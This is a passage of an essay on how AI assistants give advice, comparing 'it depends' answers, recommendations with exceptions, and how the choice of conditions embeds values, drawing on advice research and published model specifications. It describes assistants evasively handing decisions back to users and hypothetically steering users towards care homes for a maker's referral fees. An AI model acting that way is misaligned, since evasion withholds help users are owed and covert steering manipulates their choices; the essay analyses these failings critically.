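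"It depends" can seem evasive as a reply to "Which job should I take?" The user wanted a choice and didn't get one, so the assistant seems either not to know or not to want to say. Users might believe that a friend doesn't know, but they are less likely to believe it of a program that has just explained the tax on both salaries. They may well conclude that it is protecting its maker from blame.

Another explanation is that the right job depends on a fact about the user that the assistant doesn't know. Grice held that speakers can cancel an implicature (something implied but not stated) by adding to what they said, and the branches of an if-then answer do this. An assistant that says "If an extra free hour is worth more than about $26 to you, take job B; if less, take job A" gives the user everything it has evidence for. "It depends on your priorities" leaves out the $26 figure, which the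 assistant could have worked out.

An "if" suggests that the speaker doesn't know whether the condition holds. "If you have children, take job B" sounds odd to someone who mentioned their children a minute ago. They will think the assistant wasn't paying attention or is avoiding a commitment.

### Unconfident advisers and uncertain advice

People tend to like confident advisers, even when the confidence is misplaced. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* describes three experiments by Paul Price and Eric Stone in which students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that 24 invented stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonably accurate, while the other's were too extreme. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Stone said in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*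 (2001) that people assume a more confident adviser has been right more often.

That may not count against if-then answers, because Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) thought that earlier research had failed to distinguish advisers who lack confidence from advice that is uncertain. They tested the two separately in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which covers 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, using advice based on betting markets. In examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), some advisers began with "I am not sure, but", and others did not. Separately, some said the Chicago Cubs would win, while others put the chance at 57%.

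Advisers who said they were not sure got clearly lower ratings, but those who gave a probability did as well as those who made flat predictions, or better. The exception was "probably", which people rated below a flat prediction. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, quotes results from a test in which people chose between an adviser who gave approximate odds and one who made flat predictions. The same adviser won 82.4% of the choices when giving the odds, but only 16.2% when making the flat predictions. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that putting a range around a numerical forecast generally did not make people less willing to follow it.

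It also seems to matter whether advisers attribute uncertainty to the situation or to themselves. Lohre (2020) found that people thought leaders much more competent when they described a situation as uncertain than when they described themselves as uncertain, a difference of nearly a full standard deviation. And according to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

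On this evidence, "I'm not sure, but probably job B" is about the worst way to phrase the recommendation. An if-then answer doesn't need that hedge, because the assistant can be sure of each branch without knowing which one applies to the user.

But these experiments mostly concern facts that nobody could know yet, such as who would win a game. An if-then answer about values leaves the user to supply the missing information, which Price and Stone's students and Gaertig and Simmons's sports fans never had to do. Some people will appreciate being asked, and others will feel that the assistant has handed them its work.

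### People who decline to take sides

In 11 experiments with 4,383 participants, Silver and Shaw studied how people react to someone who won't take a side on a moral or political question. In one experiment, a businessman considering a run for office was asked whether American football players should be allowed to kneel during the national anthem. Participants rated his trustworthiness at 3.48 out of 7 when he said he couldn't take a side, and at 5.39 when he openly disagreed with his audience. Participants who shared the audience's view also trusted him more when he disagreed with them than when he wouldn't take a side.

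People also preferred open disagreement when money was at stake. Before a game in which players could earn a bonus by cooperating, 61.2% chose a partner who had disagreed with them about gun ownership over one who had declined to take a side.

People seem to distrust neutral answers because they suspect the speaker is hiding a view. Participants thought a public figure who stayed neutral in front of liberals was secretly rather conservative, and one who stayed neutral in front of conservatives was secretly rather liberal. In another experiment, a candidate who declined to take a side on border security scored 3.04 for trust. She scored 5.02 among participants who read the same reply but also learned that she had told her husband in private that she had always been neutral. That was about the same score as she got for openly disagreeing with participants.

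Silver and Shaw also tested whether giving a reason helps. Participants imagined a new acquaintance responding to a question about gun control at a gathering of friends:

| What the acquaintance did | Trust, out of 7 | How well informed they seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Openly disagreed with the group | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Declined, saying they didn't know enough | 5.04 | 2.79 |
| Declined, saying both sides had good arguments | 4.97 | 4.69 |
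| Declined, saying they avoid politics with friends | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| Declined without a reason | 4.46 | 4.33 |

An acquaintance who pleaded ignorance regained most of the lost trust but looked uninformed. One who pointed to good arguments on both sides regained nearly as much and looked better informed than anyone else. This is mildly encouraging for if-then answers, which explain in more detail why the speaker hasn't picked a side. However, Silver and Shaw's participants were judging what someone believed about a public controversy. A user with two job offers may have less reason to suspect a hidden opinion, because they aren't asking which job the assistant would like for itself.

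Other researchers have found that the way a person avoids taking sides affects how others judge them. Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, reports on 11 studies by Gabrielle Adams and colleagues, in which people judged someone who claimed to be neutral about as immoral as someone with the opposite view. Yet according to a Rotman School of Management article on the same research, participants rated completely opting out of the conversation as highly as agreeing with them. That is hard to reconcile with Silver and Shaw's results, though Adams's team asked about morality and Silver and Shaw asked mainly about trust. If the finding about opting out holds for assistants, openly saying "I don't give opinions on that" would hurt an assistant's reputation less than claiming to have no leaning.

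### How people rate noncommittal AI replies

Users can be more satisfied with a wrong answer than with no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI's replies to 18 factual questions. Some replies were correct and others false, and most participants also saw refusals. People were most satisfied with the correct answers, then the false ones, then the refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. Refusing some questions also did not make people think the AI's other answers were more accurate. A refusal is closer to a deferral, such as "only you can decide", than to an if-then answer, so these findings are mainly a warning about deferrals.

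Replies can also both help and annoy people. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that, among 210 participants, hedged messages from an AI led to some of the best decisions about whether to accept its answers. But participants found working with the AI less smooth than when its messages were generic, and rated it lower for understanding (3.24 out of 5, against 4.08). The hedges in this study also expressed uncertainty about facts.

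Balanced replies do better on political subjects. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people rated their trust in a balanced chatbot at 5.49, compared with 5.17 for one that agreed with them and 4.56 for one that opposed them. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that balanced answers got average approval scores above 0.60 from both the more liberal and the more conservative side, although each side preferred answers that favoured it.

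A third study suggests the opposite. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) had people discuss opinions with several versions of an AI, and the "objective" version scored 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. The lower score may be due more to the objective version challenging people than to its balance, because people became less confident in their views in 13.9% of its discussions, compared with 3.6% of the ordinary version's.

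People reading about politics can be satisfied with a fair summary because they don't have to do anything next. Someone who must reply to two employers by Friday needs more, so a balanced comparison of the two jobs would probably not be rated as highly as balanced political answers are.

### When the assistant hands the decision back

Some users have complained that if-then answers seem evasive. Tryon, in *After automation*, describes asking ChatGPT late one night whether to start sleep training a baby and being told "It depends." Tryon later founded a company that sells more definite answers, so is not a neutral source, but many parents would sympathise.

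JA Westenberg makes a more developed complaint in *AI-indecision is a recursive trap* (2026), which imagines someone deciding whether to close a product line that three people depend on, or fund it for two more quarters. The model sets out both cases fairly. When the user asks it to weigh them, it says that only the user knows their values. When the user tells it to assume some values, it asks questions. Eventually it makes a recommendation, but then lists assumptions the user might want to revisit, and the user revisits them. Days or weeks later, the user still hasn't decided. The user wanted a push and got "an oracle that hands the tie-breaking back to you with every prompt."

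This complaint is awkward for anyone who favours recommendations with a stated exception, since the model in the story does eventually give something like one. The problem is that the model keeps changing the conditions. The user only needs to check an exception such as "unless you need the extra $25,000 to clear a debt" once. If the user asks again without adding anything, the assistant should repeat the same recommendation with the same exception.

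Most of the reply to the complaint also comes from Westenberg, who argues that no further fact could break some ties. Westenberg retells the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves halfway between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Westenberg also cites the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who argued that nothing can guarantee a yes-or-no decision within a fixed time if the input varies continuously, because some inputs will always be so close to the dividing line that the decision takes longer. Westenberg concludes that long deliberation of this kind produces no new information, and that the user should close the tab and choose.

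With the two jobs, users near the $26 threshold would take longest to decide, but they lose little if they choose wrongly, so spending three weeks on the question would be silly. Options that are "on a par", in Ruth Chang's sense, can differ in much more important ways, but more analysis won't settle the choice between them either.

An assistant isn't evading the question when it says that two options are really tied. It can still be more helpful than the one in Westenberg's story by telling the user that the options are too close for further analysis to help and offering to pick one. This offer is somewhat risky, because people may take any verdict as a way out. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that people followed moral advice just as readily when it came without reasons, and suggested that advice offers an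 easy way out of a dilemma. That is worrying if the dilemma is about how to treat someone else, but an easy way out is what a user needs when choosing between two jobs that suit them equally well.

### A test for evasion

Three questions help to separate an evasive "it depends" from a warranted one.

An if-then answer can seem evasive when the assistant already knows which condition holds. If the user has said they would pay $50 for a free hour, an assistant that replies "if your time is worth more than $26 an hour" is withholding an answer it has. The same is true of models that hesitate to advise leaving even after reading about a controlling husband. Often the assistant has good evidence but isn't certain. The user who hasn't had dinner with their children since March should probably take job B, and the assistant should say so, even if it adds an exception.

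An if-then answer can seem evasive when the assistant would give a view if pressed. Suppose the user replies "just tell me", and the assistant says to take job B because most people with these offers would prefer it. The user has added no information, so the assistant could have said this the first time. *Pretending to be Wise*, an essay on false impartiality, points out that neutrality is "a definite judgment" about the evidence. So an assistant that calls the jobs evenly matched when its best guess is job B has told the user something untrue.

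This question is harder to apply to a language model than to a person, because a model may invent a view just because someone insists. One check is to make the same request in several new conversations. If the model picks job B nearly every time and for the same reason, it probably had a view to give. If its answer varies, the pressure probably produced it. Even a consistent answer may only reflect a habit from training, so the reason must also be sound.

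An if-then answer can seem evasive when its branches don't commit to an option. "If balance matters to you, job B is worth considering" doesn't favor job B, since job A is presumably worth considering too. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn against vagueness or false neutrality in their published rules, and an assistant can easily fall into either by writing branches like this.

A condition that does commit is a poor hiding place. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, uses a mathematical model to show that an expert may leave conditions out to protect their reputation. Suppose an expert is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. A competent expert's condition predicts the right action 90% of the time, and an incompetent expert's only 50%. If the expert gives a condition and the advice turns out to be right, the chance that they are competent rises from 50% to 64%:

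0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

If it turns out to be wrong, the chance falls to 17%:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

Simple advice, such as "take the action", is right half the time whoever gives it, so nobody can judge the expert by the result. An expert who fears looking incompetent more than they want to look brilliant may therefore leave out the condition, even though including it would make the advice right 70% of the time instead of 50%. Davies is writing about factual conditions, and a user can't easily prove a value condition wrong from the outcome. But they can check the arithmetic behind the $26 figure, whereas "it depends on your priorities" contains nothing to check.

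### Rewriting an evasive reply

Here is a reply about the two jobs that fails the test:

> Both offers are good. Job A would strengthen your finances, while job B would give you a better work-life balance. The choice depends on your priorities, so it may help to think about what matters most to you.

It sounds considerate, but the user knew all of this before asking. As an if-then answer, it could become:

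> Job A pays $25,000 a year more for 960 extra hours, or about $26 an hour before tax. Job A is the better choice if you would be glad of overtime at that rate, and job B is better if you would turn it down.

As a recommendation with a stated exception, it could become:

> I recommend job B. Job A's extra pay comes to about $26 an hour before tax, and most people with offers like these would rather have the time. If you would happily work regular overtime at that rate, I recommend job A instead.

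All three replies are about 40 words long, so the evasive one doesn't save the user any reading. The if-then answer gives the calculation before the conditions, so the user can see why there are two branches before feeling put off. It doesn't favour either job, and its question is about something most people can picture.

The recommendation is less likely to seem evasive because it answers the question in its first three words. It also gives a default to users who don't know what their time is worth. But it is more likely to steer people who would be better off in job A toward the wrong job, and it relies on the claim that most people would rather have the time. If the assistant has no evidence for that claim, it is making up a default to sound decisive. Price and Stone's students might well have preferred the recommendation even then, which is a good reason not to judge these replies only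 by how much people like them.

Without that evidence, the assistant should give the if-then answer. If the user then says "just pick one", it can ask whether they would take the overtime, and recommend a job as soon as they answer.

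## Value judgements hidden in the choice of conditions

The assistant usually chooses the conditions in an if-then answer, even though the answer seems to leave value judgements to the user. In the example of the two jobs, the user decides whether a free hour is worth $26, but the assistant has already decided to compare the jobs by pay and hours rather than by which work the user would be prouder of.

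### Two accurate answers about an ageing father

Suppose a user's father is 82, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. He now needs help every day, and the user asks whether he should move in with them or into a nearby care home. The care home costs $1,200 a week. If he moved in, the user would pay $300 a week for food, equipment and some paid help, and would spend about 30 hours a week looking after him. An assistant could reply:

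> If you want your father to spend his last years with family, have him move in with you. If your career matters more to you, choose the care home.

It could also reply:

> If you want your father to have trained staff nearby day and night, choose the care home. If you are prepared to give up 30 hours a week to look after him yourself, have him move in with you.

Both replies are accurate, and each branch names the option that fits its condition. But the first reply makes the care home look like a choice for people who put work ahead of their father, so an undecided user would probably lean towards taking him in. The second makes the care home look like the responsible choice, so the same user would probably lean towards it.

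### Where the assistant's values come in

The replies differ most in which values their conditions cover. One sets closeness against a career, and the other sets professional care against the user's time. Neither has a condition for whether a brother or sister should share the work, or for what the father wants, although he is the one who would be moving. Neither mentions a child's duty to look after a parent, which would settle the question in some families.

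Wording can make a preference easy or hard to admit. "If you want to go on working full time" and "if you would put your job ahead of looking after your father" describe much the same person, but far more people would say yes to the first. Some users who would be better off choosing the care home will avoid it because they dislike the description attached to it. In the earlier calculations that would count as a user picking the wrong branch, but the assistant's wording caused the mistake.

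The order of the branches matters because a reader may stop at the first condition that fits. Most people with an elderly father want him to be with family and also want trained staff nearby, so they could say yes to whichever condition came first. Randomizing the order keeps an assistant from pushing all its users the same way, but the order each user sees may still influence their choice.

Replacing these conditions with a threshold still leaves value judgements hidden. The care home costs $900 a week more and saves the user 30 hours, so the threshold is $30 an hour. But the 30 hours include only active help. If the assistant adds the 45 hours a week when the user would have to stay in the house in case their father fell, the threshold drops to $12. If it instead subtracts from the 30 the six hours the user would otherwise spend visiting the care home, the threshold rises to $37.50. A user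 who values an hour at $20 should choose the care home at the $12 threshold and take their father in at the other two. Whether to count an evening at home with a sleeping parent as lost time is a value judgement. All three thresholds are also calculated as if time with him were only a loss, though some users would consider it the main reason to take him in.

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1960 that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", and leaving out an option may well do more damage here than anything else. Suppose the father could stay in his own house, with carers visiting several times a day:

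| Arrangement | Cost per week | User's hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| He moves in with the user | $300 | 30 |
| Carers visit him in his own house | $600 | 10 |
| He moves into the care home | $1,200 | 0 |

Compared with taking him in, the carers cost $300 more and save 20 hours, or $15 per hour saved. Compared with the care home, they save $600 but take 10 more hours, or $60 saved per extra hour. On money and time alone, the carers are the best choice for anyone who values an hour at between $15 and $60, which probably includes most users. The $30 threshold is correct for the two options in the question, but all of those users would choose the wrong arrangement if they followed it. The user asked about only two options, but people often don't know what else is available.

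An assistant has to make the same choices on any subject, including the example about adopting a dog in OpenAI's Model Spec.

### Which values models bring to advice

If an assistant's choices of conditions varied at random, they would push some users one way and some the other. A consistent bias would be more serious, and there is some evidence that models have one.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, looked for values in real conversations with Claude. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies called for a good deal of interpretation. A Claude model labelled the values in each reply, including any implied by how Claude framed a choice. For example, if a user's job didn't suit them, a suggestion to reshape the role expressed "personal agency", while a suggestion to use the job to build new skills expressed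 "professional growth".

The researchers found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies, and only 1.4% of conversations had none. Users expressed no explicit values in 54.9% of conversations, though the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the researchers also counted implied values for Claude. Even so, in more than half of these conversations Claude had to guess what mattered to the user or supply values of its own.

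Claude's replies expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often when people asked for relationship advice. It is a sensible value, but for the user with the ageing father it favours the care home. "Filial piety", which favours taking him in, was among the three-quarters of values that each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. Its rarity may only reflect how seldom people ask Claude about their parents, so it doesn't show that Claude neglects filial duty when they do. The models in the study were also mostly versions of Claude 3.5, which are now well out of date.

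Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, tested choices directly. They took 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, each with two options, and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. They grouped these values under four headings: growth, security, achievement and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each had to pick an option in every dilemma, without explaining why. The score for a value *i* is its average success against the other three:

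*R*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢⱼ + *R*ᵢₖ + *R*ᵢₗ) / 3

where *R*ᵢⱼ is the share of dilemmas between *i* and *j* in which the model picked the option that stood for *i*. All three models favoured connection least, and all three favoured growth over security. Reversing the order of the options changed only about 7.5% of their choices, so order doesn't explain the pattern.

The study has no human comparison, so it is hard to say whether the models favour connection too little. It counts "perseverance in love" as connection, for instance, so good advice to leave an unkind partner scores against connection. Van Nuenen found that models discussed leaving a relationship less readily than Reddit users did. Both results can be true, because Reddit users may favour connection even less than the models do.

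If the lean towards growth also affects which conditions a model includes, the model would tend to describe the father's situation in ways that make the care home easier to choose. Nobody seems to have tested this. The lean would be harder to spot than in a direct recommendation, because an if-then answer names both options whichever way the model leans.

Clarifying questions have the same weakness, since an assistant has to decide what matters before it can ask about it. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives the example of someone looking for a restaurant. The assistant asks whether they prefer meat or fish, whether they want somewhere elegant or informal, and what their budget is. The questions are reasonable, but the person ends up feeling that the assistant chose the restaurant. In research with colleagues from Stanford and Reddit, Banchio concludes that controlling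 which options people see, and in what order, is enough to affect what they decide.

This is useful when the assistant's goals match the user's. But if its maker earned a fee from care homes for each referral, the assistant might ask how often the father falls and never ask how he gets on with his grandchildren. Banchio also argues that an assistant with no information about a user's tastes influences people more reliably if it varies its questions. A waiter who always starts with the most expensive dish persuades some customers and loses the rest. Varying the order of branches at random can therefore help an assistant sell something, so it doesn't prove good intentions. Banchio's article gives no figures for how far real assistants steer people.

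### The same debate about scientific advice

Philosophers have debated for more than 70 years whether scientists can advise people without bringing in their own values. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they can't. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

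An assistant faces the same problem if it tells the user flatly that the father "isn't safe at home". If this is wrong, he may lose his home for nothing. If the assistant wrongly says he is safe, he may fall and lie on the kitchen floor all night. If it considers the second mistake four times as bad as the first, the treatment-threshold formula gives a threshold of 20%, so it should call him unsafe once the chance of a serious fall passes that level. If it considers the mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

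Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to people who will apply their own values. The assistant could put the chance of another serious fall this year at 30% and let the family decide whether that is too high. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis, in this case that the chance is 30%.

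Jeffrey still has defenders. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, holds that scientists should avoid significant value judgements as much as possible when making genuinely scientific choices. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable when the scientists' methods add little uncertainty of their own and their audience is unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate what they report. The weekly cost of a care home easily meets these conditions, but an estimate of the father's risk of falling based on two sentences about him does not.

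Gregor Betz extended Jeffrey's defence in 2013. He argued that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as certain as "plutonium is toxic", such as by giving a wider range, by saying only that something is possible, or by putting a disputed assumption after an "if". He modelled this on the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Under that guidance, the form of a statement depends on how much is known, and ranges from admitting that a process is poorly understood to giving a full probability distribution. The assumption after the "if" can also be a value. The scientist then reports which policy follows from that value without endorsing it, as an assistant does in an if-then answer with a value condition.

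Critics doubt that advice this cautious would be much use. *To hedge or not to hedge* points out that very few general claims about climate change, new vaccines or child development are as certain as "coal burns". A forecast that certain about the next century might have to allow for any temperature change between −5°C and 15°C. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims.

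Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, explains why translating a scientist's confidence into set phrases involves value judgements. Suppose a scientist has to report either medium or high confidence, and neither quite fits. Steele argues that the scientist must guess what policy-makers would do on hearing each phrase and consider how good or bad the results would be. Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, propose instead that the scientist should use whichever phrase brings the listener's estimate closest to the scientist's own, whatever the listener then does with it.

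Steele's argument readily applies to assistants, because they put nearly everything into short, everyday phrases. Blessenohl and Sarikaya's rule answers it well for a single fact. An assistant can choose between "likely" and "very likely" by asking which would leave the user's estimate closer to 30%, or perhaps just give the number. But the rule covers only empirical claims, and it leaves the choice of subject largely to the listener's interests. A user who has never heard of visiting carers won't show interest in them.

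Betz's defence works for each branch on its own. An assistant that tells someone to choose the care home if they want trained staff nearby isn't endorsing that wish. But all four branches in the two replies about the father are true, and the assistant still had to choose which two to give. Roussos (2023) makes a similar point about scientists in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*. Besides supplying probabilities, they help to identify the problem, the options and the consequences. In Roussos's example, planners replacing the barrier that protects London from flooding can't list suitable designs until scientists tell them which rises in sea level are possible. Once the planners learn that one design copes with a rise of up to 70 cm and a more expensive one with more, they need to know the chance of a rise above 70 cm in particular.

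The democratic argument for neutral advice applies less well to AI assistants. Scientists' moral views shouldn't decide public policy because nobody elected them, but an assistant that helps one family isn't making public policy. Blessenohl and Sarikaya add that policy-makers can't avoid scientists' values by ignoring scientists, because that would put the public at risk. A user can more easily ask someone else, such as the father's doctor or a sister, but is less likely to do so if the assistant's answer looks neutral.

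### Brokers and map-makers

One popular ideal for advisers, the "honest broker", comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. Roussos retells Pielke's example of helping someone choose a restaurant. A "pure scientist" offers research on nutrition, and a "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as where the nearest vegan restaurant is. An "issue advocate" argues for a particular place. An honest broker describes all the relevant restaurants and leaves the choice to the diner.

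Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, defines honest brokers as people who want to clarify or expand the available options, and often cites travel websites such as Expedia as examples. Neither reply about the father meets this standard, because neither mentions visiting carers. Pielke also objects to stealth advocacy, in which an adviser argues for one side while posing as neutral. An assistant would be doing this if it chose its conditions to steer the user towards a care home. But Expedia is an awkward example, because it has to put some flights at the top of the page. An honest broker listing restaurants also has to decide which ones are relevant.

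Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, develop the idea further for environmental policy. They propose that researchers map several policies based on competing political values, with the consequences of each, so that the public can debate them before policy-makers decide. The IPCC could, for example, describe the costs, risks and side effects of letting the world warm by 1.5°C, 2°C or 3.5°C. Edenhofer and Kowarsch don't want experts to set the goals, but they also reject the common view that politicians can set the goals and leave experts to find the means. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, likewise recommends that advisers offer several policy packages for different goals, and state the values behind each as separate premises without endorsing them.

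Edenhofer and Kowarsch want the map to show several routes, partly because people revise their goals when they see what those goals involve. A government might aim for 2°C, learn that growing enough crops for fuel would raise food prices, and reconsider the target. A user who wants their father to live with family may realise that he would be alone in the house from eight until six. A useful branch should therefore include the main consequence of its option. Both replies about the father mostly leave this out.

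The choice of which options to present also affects which ones people take seriously. *Politics of anticipation* argues that the IPCC gave political weight to a speculative technology, burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide, by including it in visions of the future that policy-makers could act on. Edenhofer and Kowarsch recognise this danger and want policy-makers and other affected people to help select the options. In the father's case, the assistant could ask what other arrangements the family would consider, and suggest that the user ask the father the same question.

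### When to stop adding conditions

An assistant can't make an if-then answer neutral by stating everything it has assumed, because each assumption it turns into a condition has assumptions of its own. "If you want your father to live with family, have him move in with you" assumes that he wants to come, that the user's partner agrees and that he can manage the stairs. Adding "if he wants to come" assumes, for example, that he knows how much help he would get. Listing what the answer leaves out doesn't make it neutral either, because the assistant would have to decide which omissions were worth listing.

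The same regress arises in the debate about scientific advice. Betz would have scientists stop once the remaining doubt is no greater than the doubt people accept about everyday facts. The philosopher Heather Douglas had argued in 2009 that dismissing a doubt as unimportant is itself a moral judgement. Douglas seems right about assistants, because a small chance that the father would be miserable in a care home may look unimportant to someone thinking only about the user.

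The assistant still has to stop somewhere, and it could do so by comparing the people an extra condition would help with the people it would confuse. Suppose the condition would save a share *q* of users from a wrong choice, each of whom would otherwise lose *L*. Suppose also that the longer answer would lead a share *r* to pick the wrong branch, at a loss of *M* each. The condition is worth adding when

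*qL* > *rM*

Suppose the extra length of a condition confuses 2% of users, and confusing a user is as bad as giving one the wrong recommendation. The assistant should then include a condition for the 10% whose fathers refuse to leave home, but not one for the 1% whose fathers need an unusual diet. If 1% have fathers who wander out at night, and the wrong arrangement would be 20 times as bad for them as an ordinary mistake, the assistant should include a condition for them too.

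This rule isn't neutral either. It counts only the user's losses unless someone adds the father's, and it will rarely give a branch to a value that few people hold. The assistant also has to estimate *q* from its own picture of its users. Still, a developer can write the rule down and other people can object to it, which is harder with a model's unexamined habits. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, argues that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, though they can't exclude it. Minimising that influence is a realistic aim for an assistant too.

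### Naming, inviting and disclosing

The easiest remedy is for the assistant to name an important value it has left out, for example by saying, "This doesn't take into account what your father wants." A short sentence like this could change the decision. It works for one or two omissions, but users would probably skip a list of ten. The assistant also can't name a value it hasn't thought of.

Inviting the user to add a condition can fill that gap, because the user knows about the brother who has offered to help. "Is there anything else I should know?" is easy to ask but leaves the user to work out what matters. "Could anyone else help to look after him?" is easier to answer but covers only what the assistant thought of. Timing probably matters too, because someone who has just read that the choice is between family and career may not think of visiting carers. For a decision this serious,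 the assistant should therefore ask an open question before giving the branches.

The assistant could also disclose which way it leans, so that the user can allow for it. Blessenohl and Sarikaya doubt that this works for scientists, because an adviser's values can affect their claims in so many ways that a non-expert can't correct for the effect. An experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) supports them. People guessed the value of coins in jars with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

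Disclosure by an assistant has two further problems. A model may be unable to identify what influenced its choice of conditions, so the leaning it reports may be wrong. And many users would choose the care home after reading "I lean towards the care home", as the students in the knee experiment moved towards whatever the doctor recommended. If the user asks for its view anyway, the assistant should give a reason they can check. If it says it leans towards the care home because of the two falls, the user can reply that both happened on an icy path.

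None of these remedies is as useful as putting the missing option into the answer. A better reply would be:

> I'd ask your father what he wants first, because he may have a firm view. Considering only money and your time, paying carers to visit him at home is best if an hour of your time is worth between $15 and $60 to you. If it's worth less, having him move in with you is better, and if it's worth more, the care home is better. With visiting carers he would be alone at night, and I haven't allowed for that or for how much you'd enjoy his company. Could anyone else in the family help?

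This reply still gives money and time the most space, largely because they were the easiest to calculate. A user who would never put a price on an hour with their father needs a reply with branches about how safe he would be at night and how much of the day he would spend alone.

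## What AI companies' published rules ask for

Developers usually train their assistants on rules about how to give advice, and several companies publish these rules as model specifications. There is little independent guidance on how to write a specification, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026), and the companies have made different choices. Most of the rules are broad principles, so it takes some interpretation to see whether they favour if-then answers or direct recommendations.

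### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is the eighth since May 2024, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares it with the previous version, from August. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company rewrote the rules because models now take more consequential actions and face situations their instructions don't cover, so they need to understand what people intend and value. OpenAI arranges the rules under five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care.

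OpenAI treats the first of these as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes a statement that describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". For the user with two job offers, this suggests an answer that depends on what they value. But GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model, often won't know what the user values.

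*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the most relevant passage. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to new information, overlooked consequences or a chance to reflect. For example, GPT can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email. But a guess about what the user would eventually choose doesn't count as the user's choice.

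Suppose the user who hasn't had dinner with their children since March asks for help accepting job A. GPT can say that job B looks like a better fit, but if the user still wants job A, it should help them accept. The passage rules out acting on the guess that job B is better, such as by turning down job A on the user's behalf, but it doesn't rule out a direct recommendation, because the user can ignore one.

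A new section on context addresses the related danger of an assistant relying too confidently on its memory. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT should carry over preferences from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves, while keeping what they said separate from what it inferred. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) adds that GPT should make its assumptions visible and easy to change, so that personalisation doesn't quietly steer people's choices. Under this rule, GPT could say "You told me in March that you wanted shorter hours, so I'd take job B, unless that has changed", but not just "Take job B" based on the same memory.

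OpenAI illustrates its rule on users' control over decisions with a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore the earlier request, and flatly refusing would apply that request too strictly. In the approved reply, GPT asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

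The section on human agency also has a new default of strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. If a user has said they want to learn a skill and then asks GPT to do the task, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing it over and working on it together. OpenAI warns against turning a request for help into a lecture nobody asked for. That warning matters for if-then answers too, since a person who asks which of two cafés to go to doesn't want to be taught how to work out their own preferences.

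Under "act with care", GPT should briefly show the important trade-offs when there are several reasonable ways to do something and the user would probably want to compare them. This is close to a rule in favour of if-then answers, but a balanced survey would also comply. For example, "Job B pays less and leaves you more time" shows a trade-off without saying when to choose that job.

GPT should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that GPT shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks people want to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) says more simply that the model can take a side when asked. The difference matters for a question like "what do you think?", which asks for a view without specifying which one, unlike "Argue the libertarian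 case."

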